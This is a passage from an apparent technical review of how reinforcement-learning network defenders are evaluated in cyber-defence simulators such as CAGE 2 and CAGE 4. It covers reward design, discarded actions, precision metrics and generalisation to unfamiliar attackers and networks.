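and the value of whatever follows is multiplied by γᵈ. With γ = 0.99, this factor is about 0.95 for a five-step action. KEEP's training program discounts once per decision instead, so it treats a five-step restoration as though it took no longer than a one-step action. It also credits rewards that arrive during an action to the next decision. If the attacker does damage while the agent is restoring a server, the penalty counts against whatever the agent chooses afterwards.

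The Alan Turing Institute's *R3ACE*, released in 2025, has no turns, so nothing pauses while the defender decides what to do. It consists of three physical or virtual machines: a web server, a client that sends it requests, and an attacker that tries to overload it. The defender runs on the server and can block either of the other machines' addresses, but doesn't know which one is the attacker's. The defender can also see how many requests are succeeding through a separate connection that the attack can't reach, an advantage few real defenders would have. Because the problem is also very small, R3ACE is better for studying timing than for showing that a defender could protect a company.

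### One discarded action

CAGE 4 keeps its time steps equal, but its actions take different numbers of steps. Restore takes five, Remove takes three, and analysing a machine or placing a decoy takes two. According to the documentation, agents should wait for one action to finish before starting another. Rice and colleagues examined what happens when an agent doesn't wait.

Suppose an agent starts restoring server A at step 10, which keeps the agent busy until the end of step 14. At step 11, an alert about server B arrives, and the policy selects Restore for that server too.

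1. The simulator checks the order and finds it valid.
2. It then finds that the agent is busy and discards the order, without saving it for later or reporting an error.
3. It deducts one point, the same charge as for a Restore that runs.
4. It records the agent's action for that step as Sleep.
5. It marks the agent's action as in progress, which refers to server A. The observation that the challenge documents leaves this marker out, so a policy that relies on it gets no sign that the order failed.

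The attacker still holds server B. If the policy repeats the order at every step, it loses a point at each step from 11 to 15, and the Restore begins only at step 15. If it assumes that the first order worked, it may leave the attacker there indefinitely. The standard record would show the agent as idle.

The maintainers intended the simulator to ignore such orders. The penalty for issuing them is harder to justify, because its stated purpose is to reflect a machine's downtime and a discarded Restore causes no downtime.

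### What the discarded actions cost

KEEP and H-MARL Expert avoid the problem because their own software reads the busy marker and waits. To measure the effect of this check, Rice and colleagues switched it off and ran each defender on the same 100 episodes.

| Average per episode | KEEP | H-MARL Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Score with the check | −187.32 | −136.43 |
| Score without the check | −286.90 | −282.41 |
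| Difference | 99.58 | 145.98 |
| Restores sent to busy agents without the check | 102.58 | 145.98 |

The result is clearest for H-MARL Expert, where the simulator carried out exactly the same actions in all 100 episodes with and without the check. The network was equally secure both times, but the penalty more than doubled the defender's loss. For KEEP, the penalty also explains the difference, except for a remainder that could be chance.

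The Restore penalty also affects the normal scores. KEEP sends 77.46 Restores per episode, which account for 41.4 per cent of its loss. H-MARL Expert sends 37.20, which account for 27.3 per cent of its loss. H-MARL Expert leads by 50.89 points, and 40.3 of those points come from restoring less often. The reward tables in the challenge's documentation don't list this penalty, so a reader could easily conclude that H-MARL Expert is much better at protecting services.

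A discarded order can also do harm when nothing replaces it. In one experiment, a rule standing in for a human supervisor read the true state and ordered Restores on compromised machines. Against Wrecker, the more destructive attacker, the simulator carried out only 60.5 per cent of the rule's orders to KEEP's agents and 35.8 per cent of those to H-MARL Expert's. When the rule waited for each agent to become free, scores improved by 172.7 points for KEEP and 316.3 for H-MARL Expert. Charges explain only 11.8 and 20.9 of these points. The rest came from the lost orders and from the rule's long pause after each order, whether or not the order had worked.

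The researchers had earlier concluded that H-MARL Expert was much harder to supervise than KEEP. The rule had recovered only 14 per cent of the extra loss that Wrecker caused H-MARL Expert, compared with 49 per cent for KEEP. Once the rule waited, it recovered 59 per cent for H-MARL Expert and 67 per cent for KEEP, and these figures are uncertain enough that the remaining gap may not be real.

Ignoring the marker during training has less obvious effects. In four pairs of training runs, the KEEP policies trained without the check scored higher after 100 updates but lower after 200, 300 and 400. At 400 updates they averaged −708, against −458 for those trained with it, although both groups were tested with the check. The experiment had only four pairs and can't separate the effect of the charges from that of the other changes to training.

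Language models can make the same mistake. The defender in *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders* could see the busy marker, but its prompt left out the option of doing nothing. Its developers grouped 499 of its decisions from one episode by the reason it gave. In one group of 101 decisions, the defender typically explained that it was still placing a decoy, but ordered an analysis anyway.

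Rice and colleagues recommend that the simulator report an error when it discards an order, include the marker in the documented observation, and penalise only the Restores that it accepts.

### One number for several aims

Even a reward that works as documented has to combine several aims in one number. Hicks and colleagues give typical values of −2 for a compromised machine, −1 for restoring one and +0.1 for doing nothing. The balance between these aims depends largely on whether the −2 applies once or at every step until the machine is clean, which they don't specify.

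In a hypothetical ten-step episode, the attacker takes over one machine at step 3. One defender restores it at step 4 and does nothing at the other nine steps. A second defender does nothing in all ten steps.

| | Penalty applies once | Penalty applies at every step |
|---|---|---|
| Restores the machine at step 4 | −2 − 1 + 0.9 = −2.1 | −2 − 1 + 0.9 = −2.1 |
| Does nothing | −2 + 1.0 = −1.0 | 8 × (−2) + 1.0 = −15.0 |

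If the penalty applies once, a defender scores better by leaving the attacker in place, and a learner will discover this. If it applies at every step, restoring the machine scores far better. Neither version measures how much work users lost during the restoration.

In CAGE 2, the defender loses 0.1 points for each step that the attacker controls a user machine, and 1 point each time it uses Restore. Restoring a user machine therefore improves the score only if it keeps the attacker out for more than ten steps. Bates and colleagues argue that this gives defenders the wrong priorities, because the attacker has to pass through user machines to reach the server that runs the factory. Defenders they trained on this reward restored machines about 86 times per episode, but only 16 of those restorations were on user machines.

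Different weights can also change which defender looks best. In the Swedish experiment, with users present and the attacker heading straight for the payroll machine, the best learned defender reduced the points lost to the attack by 1,228 compared with doing nothing, but lost 4,157 through its own actions. An organisation would have to weight attack damage about 3.4 times as heavily for that defender to be better than doing nothing. Against the attacker that explored widely, it saved 7,843 points and lost 5,565 through its own actions, so it would still be worthwhile if attack damage counted for only three-quarters as much. These calculations rescore existing behaviour, and a defender trained with other weights might act differently.

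### Sparse and dense rewards

A dense reward gives the learner feedback on many states and actions, while a sparse reward gives feedback on only a few outcomes. Most cyber simulators use dense rewards because they can speed up learning. Bates and colleagues tested whether this is a good choice, using Yawning Titan networks of 2 to 50 machines in a line and MiniCAGE, the fast version of CAGE 2. They trained 25 defenders for each combination of settings and tested each for 1,000 episodes.

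Rewards on different scales can't be compared directly, so the researchers counted compromised machines. If the attacker takes over a machine and the defender restores it within the same step, the network is clean by the time the simulator calculates the reward, and a count at the end of the step would miss the compromise. The researchers therefore used the higher of two counts, one taken during the step and one at its end.

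| Reward | Yawning Titan, average | MiniCAGE, average | MiniCAGE, worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse positive: +1 if no machine is compromised | 2.69 | 1.29 | 3.11 |
| Sparse negative: −1 if the attacker reaches its final goal | 10.29 | 2.77 | 3.64 |
| Sparse positive and negative: both of the above | 2.00 | 1.35 | 2.93 |
| Dense: −1 for each compromised machine | 6.29 | not tested | not tested |
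| Dense with action costs | 6.21 | 1.41 | 2.02 |

The figures are the number of compromised machines per step, so lower is better. The attacker's final goal is to hold every machine in Yawning Titan and to disrupt the operational server in MiniCAGE. The last row for MiniCAGE is CAGE 2's standard reward.

The two rewards that give points for a clean network did best on average in both simulators. They are easy to learn from because every episode starts with a clean network, so the defender earns points from the beginning. The purely negative reward did worst because the defender receives fewer penalties as it improves, which leaves it little to learn from. Scoring a clean network 0 and any other state −1, instead of +1 and 0, made little difference in most tests, so the advantage comes mainly from the sparse design rather than the positive sign.

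Counting compromises within each step showed that a high reward did not always mean good security. When the attacker moved first in Yawning Titan, defenders trained with the sparse positive reward restored a machine in all 100 steps and earned the maximum 100 points, yet the attacker had compromised a machine in 90 per cent of those steps. No defender could have prevented this with that order of turns, but on a real network a machine under constant restoration would be unusable. The paper reports that sparse rewards can lead defenders to use costly actions sparingly. This was true in MiniCAGE, but in this Yawning Titan test the defenders whose reward included action costs restored less often, about 81 times.

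In MiniCAGE, the sparse positive reward had a small advantage, but its worst results were worse. The table below shows how often the attacker succeeded in each part of the network during a 100-step episode.

| Successes per episode | Sparse positive | Sparse positive and negative | CAGE 2's standard reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disrupted the operational server | 0.28 | 2.56 | 0.03 |
| Gained administrator access to the operational server | 0.33 | 3.94 | 8.12 |
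| Gained administrator access in the middle subnet | 1.31 | 2.72 | 21.80 |
| Gained administrator access to user machines | 20.64 | 22.16 | 4.20 |

Bates and colleagues prefer the sparse positive policy because it mostly confined the attacker to user machines, which matter least. But it allowed about nine times as many disruptions of the server as the policy trained with the standard reward, and the point of the scenario is to keep that server running. A factory might reasonably choose the standard reward, while an organisation more worried about stolen data might choose the sparse positive one. Of the two sparse rewards, only the combined one penalises disruption, yet defenders trained with it allowed far more. The researchers suggest that better-tuned training might fix such failures.

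The lack of tuning also limits the comparison, because the ranking of rewards might change among stronger defenders. Defenders trained on CAGE 2's standard reward averaged −0.99 per step by that reward, or about −99 per episode, while a leading competition entry scored about −11 against the same attacker in the original version. Much better defence is therefore possible in this game than any of these policies achieved. Sparse rewards are a sensible starting point for a simulator, but a real network often starts in an unknown condition, and nobody can confirm at every step that it is clean.

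### Machines lost and services kept running

Hicks and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes unreliable once people optimise for it. An average reward shows how well the defender has learned the reward, but not whether the reward was a good one. They recommend also recording which machines the attacker reaches, how often, and where the defender acts. These records showed that one MiniCAGE policy mostly lost user machines while the other lost the middle of the network, even though their averages of 1.29 and 1.41 compromised machines were almost the same.

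Evaluators should measure services separately too. Alan Turing Institute researchers score R3ACE by the share of the client's requests that the server answers. A defender that blocks both addresses stops the attack but scores zero while it blocks them. This score would not reflect an intruder copying data without slowing the server, so evaluators should also count compromised machines.

These measures are more trustworthy if they come from the simulator's state. CAGE 4's evaluation script adds up the rewards that a competitor's software reports to it, so that software could change its own score. An independent count of lost machines and failed services would reveal a score that didn't match what happened.

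### Why precision needs a criterion

Some CAGE 4 papers also report recovery precision, the share of a defender's recovery actions that were correct:

precision = correct recoveries ÷ all recoveries

KEEP's Restores had a precision of 45.6 per cent, counting a Restore as correct if the attacker held the machine just before the Restore finished. Rice and colleagues compared this with a simple rule that could see the true state and overrode KEEP whenever an agent had a compromised machine. With the rule, precision rose to 65.2 per cent, but the score fell from −187.32 to −520.29.

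The rule was better at recovering machines. With it, the simulator carried out about 114 Restores per episode, of which about 74 were correct, compared with about 35 of 77 for KEEP alone. But the rule issued about 402 orders per episode without checking whether agents were busy, and each order lowered its score. When the rule waited for agents to become free, the simulator carried out exactly the same actions and the score was −192.84, too close to KEEP's score to distinguish the two.

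The definition of "correct" matters just as much. If a Restore counts as correct whenever the machine has had an alert since its last recovery, KEEP's precision rises from 45.6 to 71.6 per cent. By the same standard, the targets the rule would have chosen score 70.1 per cent, so a rule with access to the true state looks no better than a policy whose choices are often guesses. ACDZero, another learned defender, has a published precision of 71 per cent against 61 for KEEP, but its paper doesn't define "correct".

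Precision also ignores the machines that a defender never tries to recover. A defender that makes one correct Restore in an episode and then stops has a precision of 100 per cent, however many machines the attacker takes afterwards.

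## Whether a defender copes with networks and attacks it has not met

A learned defender usually faces the same attacker and network in testing as in training, so its score may depend on behaviour that works only in that setting. If a scripted attacker always crosses the same three machines, a defender can score well by guarding only those three. It would then do little to stop an attacker that takes another route.

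A fixed layout can cause the same problem. Many learned defenders receive the network as a list of hosts in a set order. If the most important server is always the ninth entry, a defender can learn to protect that entry without learning anything about servers.

King, Bowman and Huang (2025), in *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, treat network defence as a family of decision problems that differ in context, such as network layout. They seek the policy with the highest expected return in contexts held back from training. Company networks change, so defenders need testing outside their training environment, unlike chess agents, whose board is always the same.

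### Swapping the two CAGE 2 attackers

CAGE 2 has two active attackers, the direct B-line and the exploratory Meander, which makes it simple to test a defender against an attacker it has not met. McFadden and colleagues trained defenders on MiniCAGE against B-line, Meander or a mix of the two, then tested each defender against all three.

| Trained against | Score against B-line | Score against Meander | Score against the mix |
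|---|---|---|---|
| B-line | −19.0 | −104.1 | −61.4 |
| Meander | −79.0 | −61.0 | −70.2 |
| The mix | −40.2 | −79.2 | −60.2 |

The B-line specialist scored 85 points worse against Meander than against B-line. Meander's greater difficulty accounts for 42 of those points, because even Meander's own specialist scored that much worse against it than the B-line specialist did against B-line. The other 43 points come from having trained against the wrong attacker. The Meander specialist scored only 18 points worse against B-line than against Meander, but that drop understates the effect of unfamiliarity, since it scored 60 points worse against B-line than the defender trained for that attacker.

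Training on the mix reduced the damage from an unfamiliar attacker, but the mixed defender scored about 20 points worse against each attacker than the specialist for that attacker. McFadden and colleagues conclude that the mixed defender also did best against the mix, but its lead over the B-line specialist there is only 1.2 points, far too small to distinguish from chance.

Changing the order of moves can sharply lower a defender's score, even when the attacker and the network stay the same. The score of a defender trained to move before the attacker fell from −17.2 to −72.7 when the attacker moved first. A defender trained to move second lost less when it had to move first, with its score falling from −15.8 to −21.0.

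Other defenders coped better with a change of attacker. In *General Autonomous Cybersecurity Defense* (2025), a defender trained against Meander scored −15.93 against B-line, and one trained against B-line scored −20.76 against Meander. The studies used different defenders and different versions of the game, so it isn't clear which difference led to the better scores.

King and colleagues made the same swap with defenders that represent the network as a graph. Against the unfamiliar attacker, these defenders did about as well as an earlier one without a graph. Their defender trained only on Meander did slightly worse against Meander than one trained on both attackers. Specialising therefore doesn't always help, and the 20-point drop with mixed training on MiniCAGE may partly reflect how those defenders were trained.

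### The same attackers at half speed

King and colleagues also slowed the two attackers by giving each a 50 per cent chance of doing nothing on any turn. A real intruder might also be slower than a script. The loss of one leading CAGE 2 entry, from Cardiff University, grew by as much as 1,982 per cent, even though a slower attack should be easier to stop. An increase of that size would turn a loss of 17 points into one of about 350.

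Cardiff's defender has a separate policy for each attacker and a rule that chooses which policy to use. Against the slow Meander, the rule chose the policy for B-line. King and colleagues' own defender scored about 50 per cent better against the slow B-line than against the normal one. Against the slow Meander, it scored about the same as against the normal one, or slightly better.

They credit the graph design for this. But the defender in this test used a version of the design that works on only one size of network, and it had a single policy trained against both attackers. The lack of a selector may therefore explain the result as much as the graph does.

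### How a policy can accept a network of any size

A standard neural network has a fixed number of inputs and outputs. If it has 52 inputs for 13 hosts, it has no input for a fourteenth host and no output for restoring it. A graph neural network avoids this by applying the same calculation to every host. Each host is a node with a list of features, such as its operating system, and each connection is an edge. In one layer, every node v updates its features:

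new features of v = σ(W × average features of v and its neighbours + b)

W and b are learned numbers that all nodes share, and σ is a fixed non-linear function. The size of W depends on the number of features, not the number of hosts. Two layers give each node information from nodes up to two connections away. A further calculation, also the same for every host, then scores each possible action on that host. With ten actions per host, 13 hosts produce 130 scores, and a fourteenth host adds ten more without retraining. Reordering the hosts reorders the scores but does not change their values.

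In this simple version, the scores for a host don't reflect events in distant parts of the network. King and colleagues therefore built another version that adds a learned summary of the whole network to each host's features. They trained each type of defender on one random network in Yawning Titan and tested it on 50 others of the same size. A score of 1 in these tests means the attacker never compromised a host.

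| Defender | 10 hosts | 20 hosts | 40 hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 0.251 | 0.231 | 0.168 |
| Graph, one size only | 0.425 | −0.133 | −0.097 |
| Graph, any size | 0.268 | 0.544 | 0.931 |
| Graph, any size, with summary | 0.817 | 0.563 | 0.996 |

The one-size graph version did worse than the standard neural network on the larger computer networks, so using a graph isn't enough by itself. The any-size versions did best on 40 hosts, perhaps because a larger training network exposes the defender to more varied situations. Defenders trained on 40 hosts also worked on networks of other sizes. The version with the summary stayed close to perfect on networks of up to 50 hosts, but beyond that its score fell faster than the simple version's.

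On CAGE 2, renumbering every host changed the any-size defenders' scores by less than 2 per cent but made the one-size defender almost as bad as choosing actions at random. Adding or removing one host usually made little difference, but both any-size defenders had difficulty with eight extra user machines. They also did slightly worse than specialised defenders on the standard network. Their average scores across six standard tests added up to −60 with the summary and −62 without it, against −55 for Cardiff's defender.

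In *Structural Generalization in Autonomous Cyber Incident Response with Message-Passing Neural Networks* (2024), graph-based defenders could protect new variants of a network without retraining, but they did worse than standard policies trained for each variant. *An Attentive Graph Agent for Topology-Adaptive Cyber Defence* (2025) reports that a policy trained on one network scored about as well on networks of other sizes as policies trained on those networks, though its scores varied more on layouts less like the one it was trained on.

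A defender can also handle changing network layouts without using a graph. In *Entity-based Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defence*, Symes Thompson and Mavroudis (2024) use a Transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, and feed it each host as a separate item. The Transformer clearly beat a standard neural network when both trained on many layouts of the same size, and matched it when both trained on a single layout.

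### TERLA's five actions

TERLA, from *Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks*, also starts with a graph but condenses any network into 70 numbers. The policy then chooses one of five actions. It can do nothing, check the host with the fewest signs of compromise, or act on the host with the most by removing the attacker, restoring the host or placing a decoy on it. A fixed rule finds that host from the alerts, so the policy has five choices however large the network is, but it can't choose a different target.

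Its developers tested TERLA on CAGE 4, with 100 episodes for each type of defender.

| Defenders | Average score |
|---|---|
| No action | −6,650 |
| Random actions | −5,150 |
| Standard, one per part of the network | −2,825 |
| TERLA, one per part of the network | −2,773 |
| TERLA, one policy used in all five parts | −2,048 |

Sharing one policy improved the score, probably because the policy could learn from all five parts of the network at once. TERLA acted only 6 to 7 per cent of the time, compared with about a third for the standard defenders.

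However, TERLA's shared policy was tested in the same five parts of the network it had trained in, against the same attacker. Its scores are also far below KEEP's score of about −190 on the same challenge. Because the five parts differ in size, the experiment is good evidence that one policy can serve networks of different sizes, but it is weak evidence that the policy would protect a new network well.

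Larger networks might also cause a problem with TERLA's summary, which adds up the hosts' features and then rescales the total. King and colleagues use an average or a maximum instead, because sums can cause trouble when the test network is much larger than the training network.

### A harsher attacker on CAGE 4

KEEP applies King and colleagues' design for networks of any size to CAGE 4, where the network layout changes in every episode but the standard attacker stays the same. Rice and colleagues designed a more destructive attacker, Wrecker, by hand. Against Wrecker, KEEP's score fell from −187.32 to −1,115.65 and H-MARL Expert's fell from −136.43 to −842.76. Both losses were about six times as large as those against the standard attacker.

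Wrecker has the same possible actions as the standard attacker, but it takes full control of machines faster, spends more of its time doing damage, and often returns to machines it already controls. Rice and colleagues also ran KEEP against five attackers whose behaviour falls between the two. In the table, the return preference is the share of weight that the attacker puts on machines it fully controls when choosing where to act next.

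| Attacker | KEEP's score |
|---|---|
| Standard | −187.32 |
| Faster and more damaging, no return preference | −316.62 |
| The same, with a return preference of 4% | −325.11 |
| 16% | −539.17 |
| 32% | −773.08 |
| 48% | −928.16 |
| 64% (Wrecker) | −1,115.65 |

Greater speed and damage account for 129 of the 928 points that KEEP lost. The other 799 came after Rice and colleagues added the return preference, which deducts more points for each machine the attacker controls. A defender could therefore score much worse even if it made the same decisions and left the attacker in control of the same number of machines.

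A brittle defender does well in familiar conditions and badly after a modest change. Measuring how much of KEEP's loss is due to brittleness would require a defender trained from scratch against Wrecker, like the specialists in the MiniCAGE test. The researchers came closest to this by training KEEP further against Wrecker, with three training seeds. The average gains were 72, 109 and 26 points, a small part of the 928 KEEP had lost. Longer training might recover more, but these results don't suggest that unfamiliarity was the main cause.

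A defender with better information could have avoided much of the loss. The audit's figures imply that a simple rule with access to the network's true state would have scored about −275 against Wrecker, compared with KEEP's −1,116. KEEP receives only alerts, so the gap reflects poor information as well as any weakness in its policy.

A defender doesn't always do worse against unfamiliar attackers. KEEP was also tested against eight other new attackers and scored better against seven of them than against the standard one. The audit therefore shows that a standard CAGE 4 score is a poor guide to performance against a more damaging attacker, but not that KEEP had merely memorised the standard attacker's behaviour.

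An attacker that learns to get around a defence would be stronger evidence of brittleness. *Trident* (2026) trained a fairly small language model to direct attacks, and reports that it reduced defenders' performance on CAGE 4 by an average of 628 per cent and cut their reward in Cyberwheel by over 99 per cent. The attacker also learned to avoid decoys, which defeats a particular defence rather than just making each compromise more damaging. The overall percentages don't show how much each of these effects contributed.

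### The same attack in three log formats

A defender may also fail to recognise a familiar attack if the network records it differently. This cause is hard to identify if a test changes several things at once. *Evaluating Generalization Mechanisms in Autonomous Cyber Attack Agents* (2026) notes that earlier studies differ in whether they isolate one source of change, and its own test changes only the machines' network addresses.

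*ARENA* (Barbieri, Ferraz and colleagues, 2026) applies the same principle to defenders. Its framework separates the attack, the environment, the observations, the defending agent and the rules the agent must obey. An evaluator keeps the attack and the rules fixed, varies the environment and its logs, and sorts any failures by cause.

| Failure | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| Schema | The agent's report didn't follow the required format |
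| Grounding | The agent named a machine or program that its evidence didn't support |
| Budget | The agent used more queries, records or text than the evaluator allowed |
| Policy | The agent proposed an action that broke the rules, such as isolating a working server before collecting evidence |

If a run fails in several ways, ARENA records all of them and uses the first in this order as the main label. It also reports detection, attribution, cost and compliance separately, so a good result on one can't hide a bad result on another.

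The experiment used a ransomware intrusion with 11 events, which Barbieri and colleagues wrote in three log formats. Five events were malicious, three were harmless but resembled malicious ones, and three were unrelated background activity. Elastic and Splunk keep the facts about an event together but use different names for them. The third format, osquery, puts a program and its network connection in separate rows that share an identifier.

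Two rule-based agents read the logs. Both detected all five malicious events in every format, and both raised false alarms on the three lookalikes. The agent that linked the separate osquery rows always identified the program or machine responsible. The other agent read each row separately. Its correct attribution was 1.00 on Elastic and Splunk but 0.60 on osquery, where it couldn't identify the program behind two of the five events. A defender with this fault would know that an attack was under way but might stop the wrong program.

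Further checks support this explanation. Adding more lookalikes reduced the share of correct alarms from 0.62 to 0.29, but the loss of attribution stayed at 0.40. Both agents exceeded the reading budget on osquery, which needed 16 records for the 11 events. Raising the limit to 16 removed the budget failures without changing the attribution scores.

The test was very small, and its result follows almost directly from the two agents' rules. It shows that ARENA can identify the cause of a known fault, but not how often learned defenders have such faults. Barbieri and colleagues also ran a language model, Claude Opus 4.8, once. It scored 1.00 for both detection and attribution on Elastic and Splunk, but 0.20 for both on osquery. With only one run, it is unclear how typical this large drop is.

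The experiment used written records instead of live machines and varied only the log format. The researchers have specified a test on a mobile phone network, where the defender would read radio measurements instead of computer logs, but they haven't run it.

### Training against attackers that change

Varying the attacker during training can prevent a defender from learning only one attacker's behaviour. McFadden and colleagues found that 23 of 66 papers on reinforcement learning for security didn't deal with changing conditions, and another 13 did so only partly. The most common fault was assuming that the other actors never change, for example by using a fixed attacker.

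Hicks and colleagues still recommend a fixed attacker for early experiments because it makes faults easier to find. Designers can then add attackers that act partly at random, switch strategies or adapt to the defender. A program can generate variants by changing an attacker's settings, much as scenario generators vary a network. Alternatively, the attacker can learn alongside the defender, and *Evolutionary and Coevolutionary Multi-Agent Design Choices and Dynamics* (2025) extends CAGE 4 to allow this.

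The best evidence for joint training comes from a related field, the study of attacks on language models themselves. In *GPT-Red* (2026), training attackers and a varied set of defenders together produced more robust defenders than using fixed attackers. However, joint training is difficult in practice.

When the attacker learns, the defender's environment changes, which makes the defender's earlier experience less reliable. Scores also become harder to interpret, because a defender can improve and still score worse if the attacker improves faster. Researchers can freeze one side while the other trains, and then swap. This keeps the opponent fixed within each round, but the defender may become too specialised against the attacker it currently faces.

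Training a defender against the newest attacker can cause **forgetting**, where the policy loses what it learned about an older one. The attacker may then return to an old strategy, and the two sides can keep repeating earlier strategies without becoming stronger overall. Continuing to train against a collection of earlier attackers helps, but it leaves less training for each one. If the collection has 20 equally likely attackers, the defender meets each one in only 5 per cent of its episodes.

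**Training time** is manageable in a fast simulator but not with real software. In *FOE-Dreamer*, Du and Kiekintveld (2026) trained defenders on eight copies of an eight-host network of virtual machines. An episode took about eight minutes, so three days of training allowed at most about 4,100 episodes. King and colleagues trained their CAGE 2 defenders for 100,000 episodes, which would take about 72 days at that speed. Alternating between training the attacker and training the defender would multiply the time further.

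Du and Kiekintveld reduced the training needed by having the defender learn a model of the network and practise mostly inside it. The defender also learned to predict the attacker's next move from its own observations. It scored −48 against a cautious attacker and −38 against a bolder one, while a standard learning method with the same training time scored −102 and −76. This is a promising way to handle several types of attacker, but both attackers followed scripts and appeared in training. If the attacker also learned, the defender's model of the network would keep going out of date.

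Whatever the training method, the evaluator needs **held-out attackers** that had no part in training. A high score against a training partner may only mean that the two have adapted to each other. As with generated scenarios, the evaluator should hold back a whole type of attacker, because variants of one script may be too similar for a fair test. Training a specialist defender against the held-out attacker would show how much of any drop in score is due to unfamiliarity.

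CAGE 2 has too few attackers to test a defender against one it has not met, because holding one back leaves only one active attacker for training. *General Autonomous Cybersecurity Defense* used only the two supplied attackers because designing a new one is difficult.
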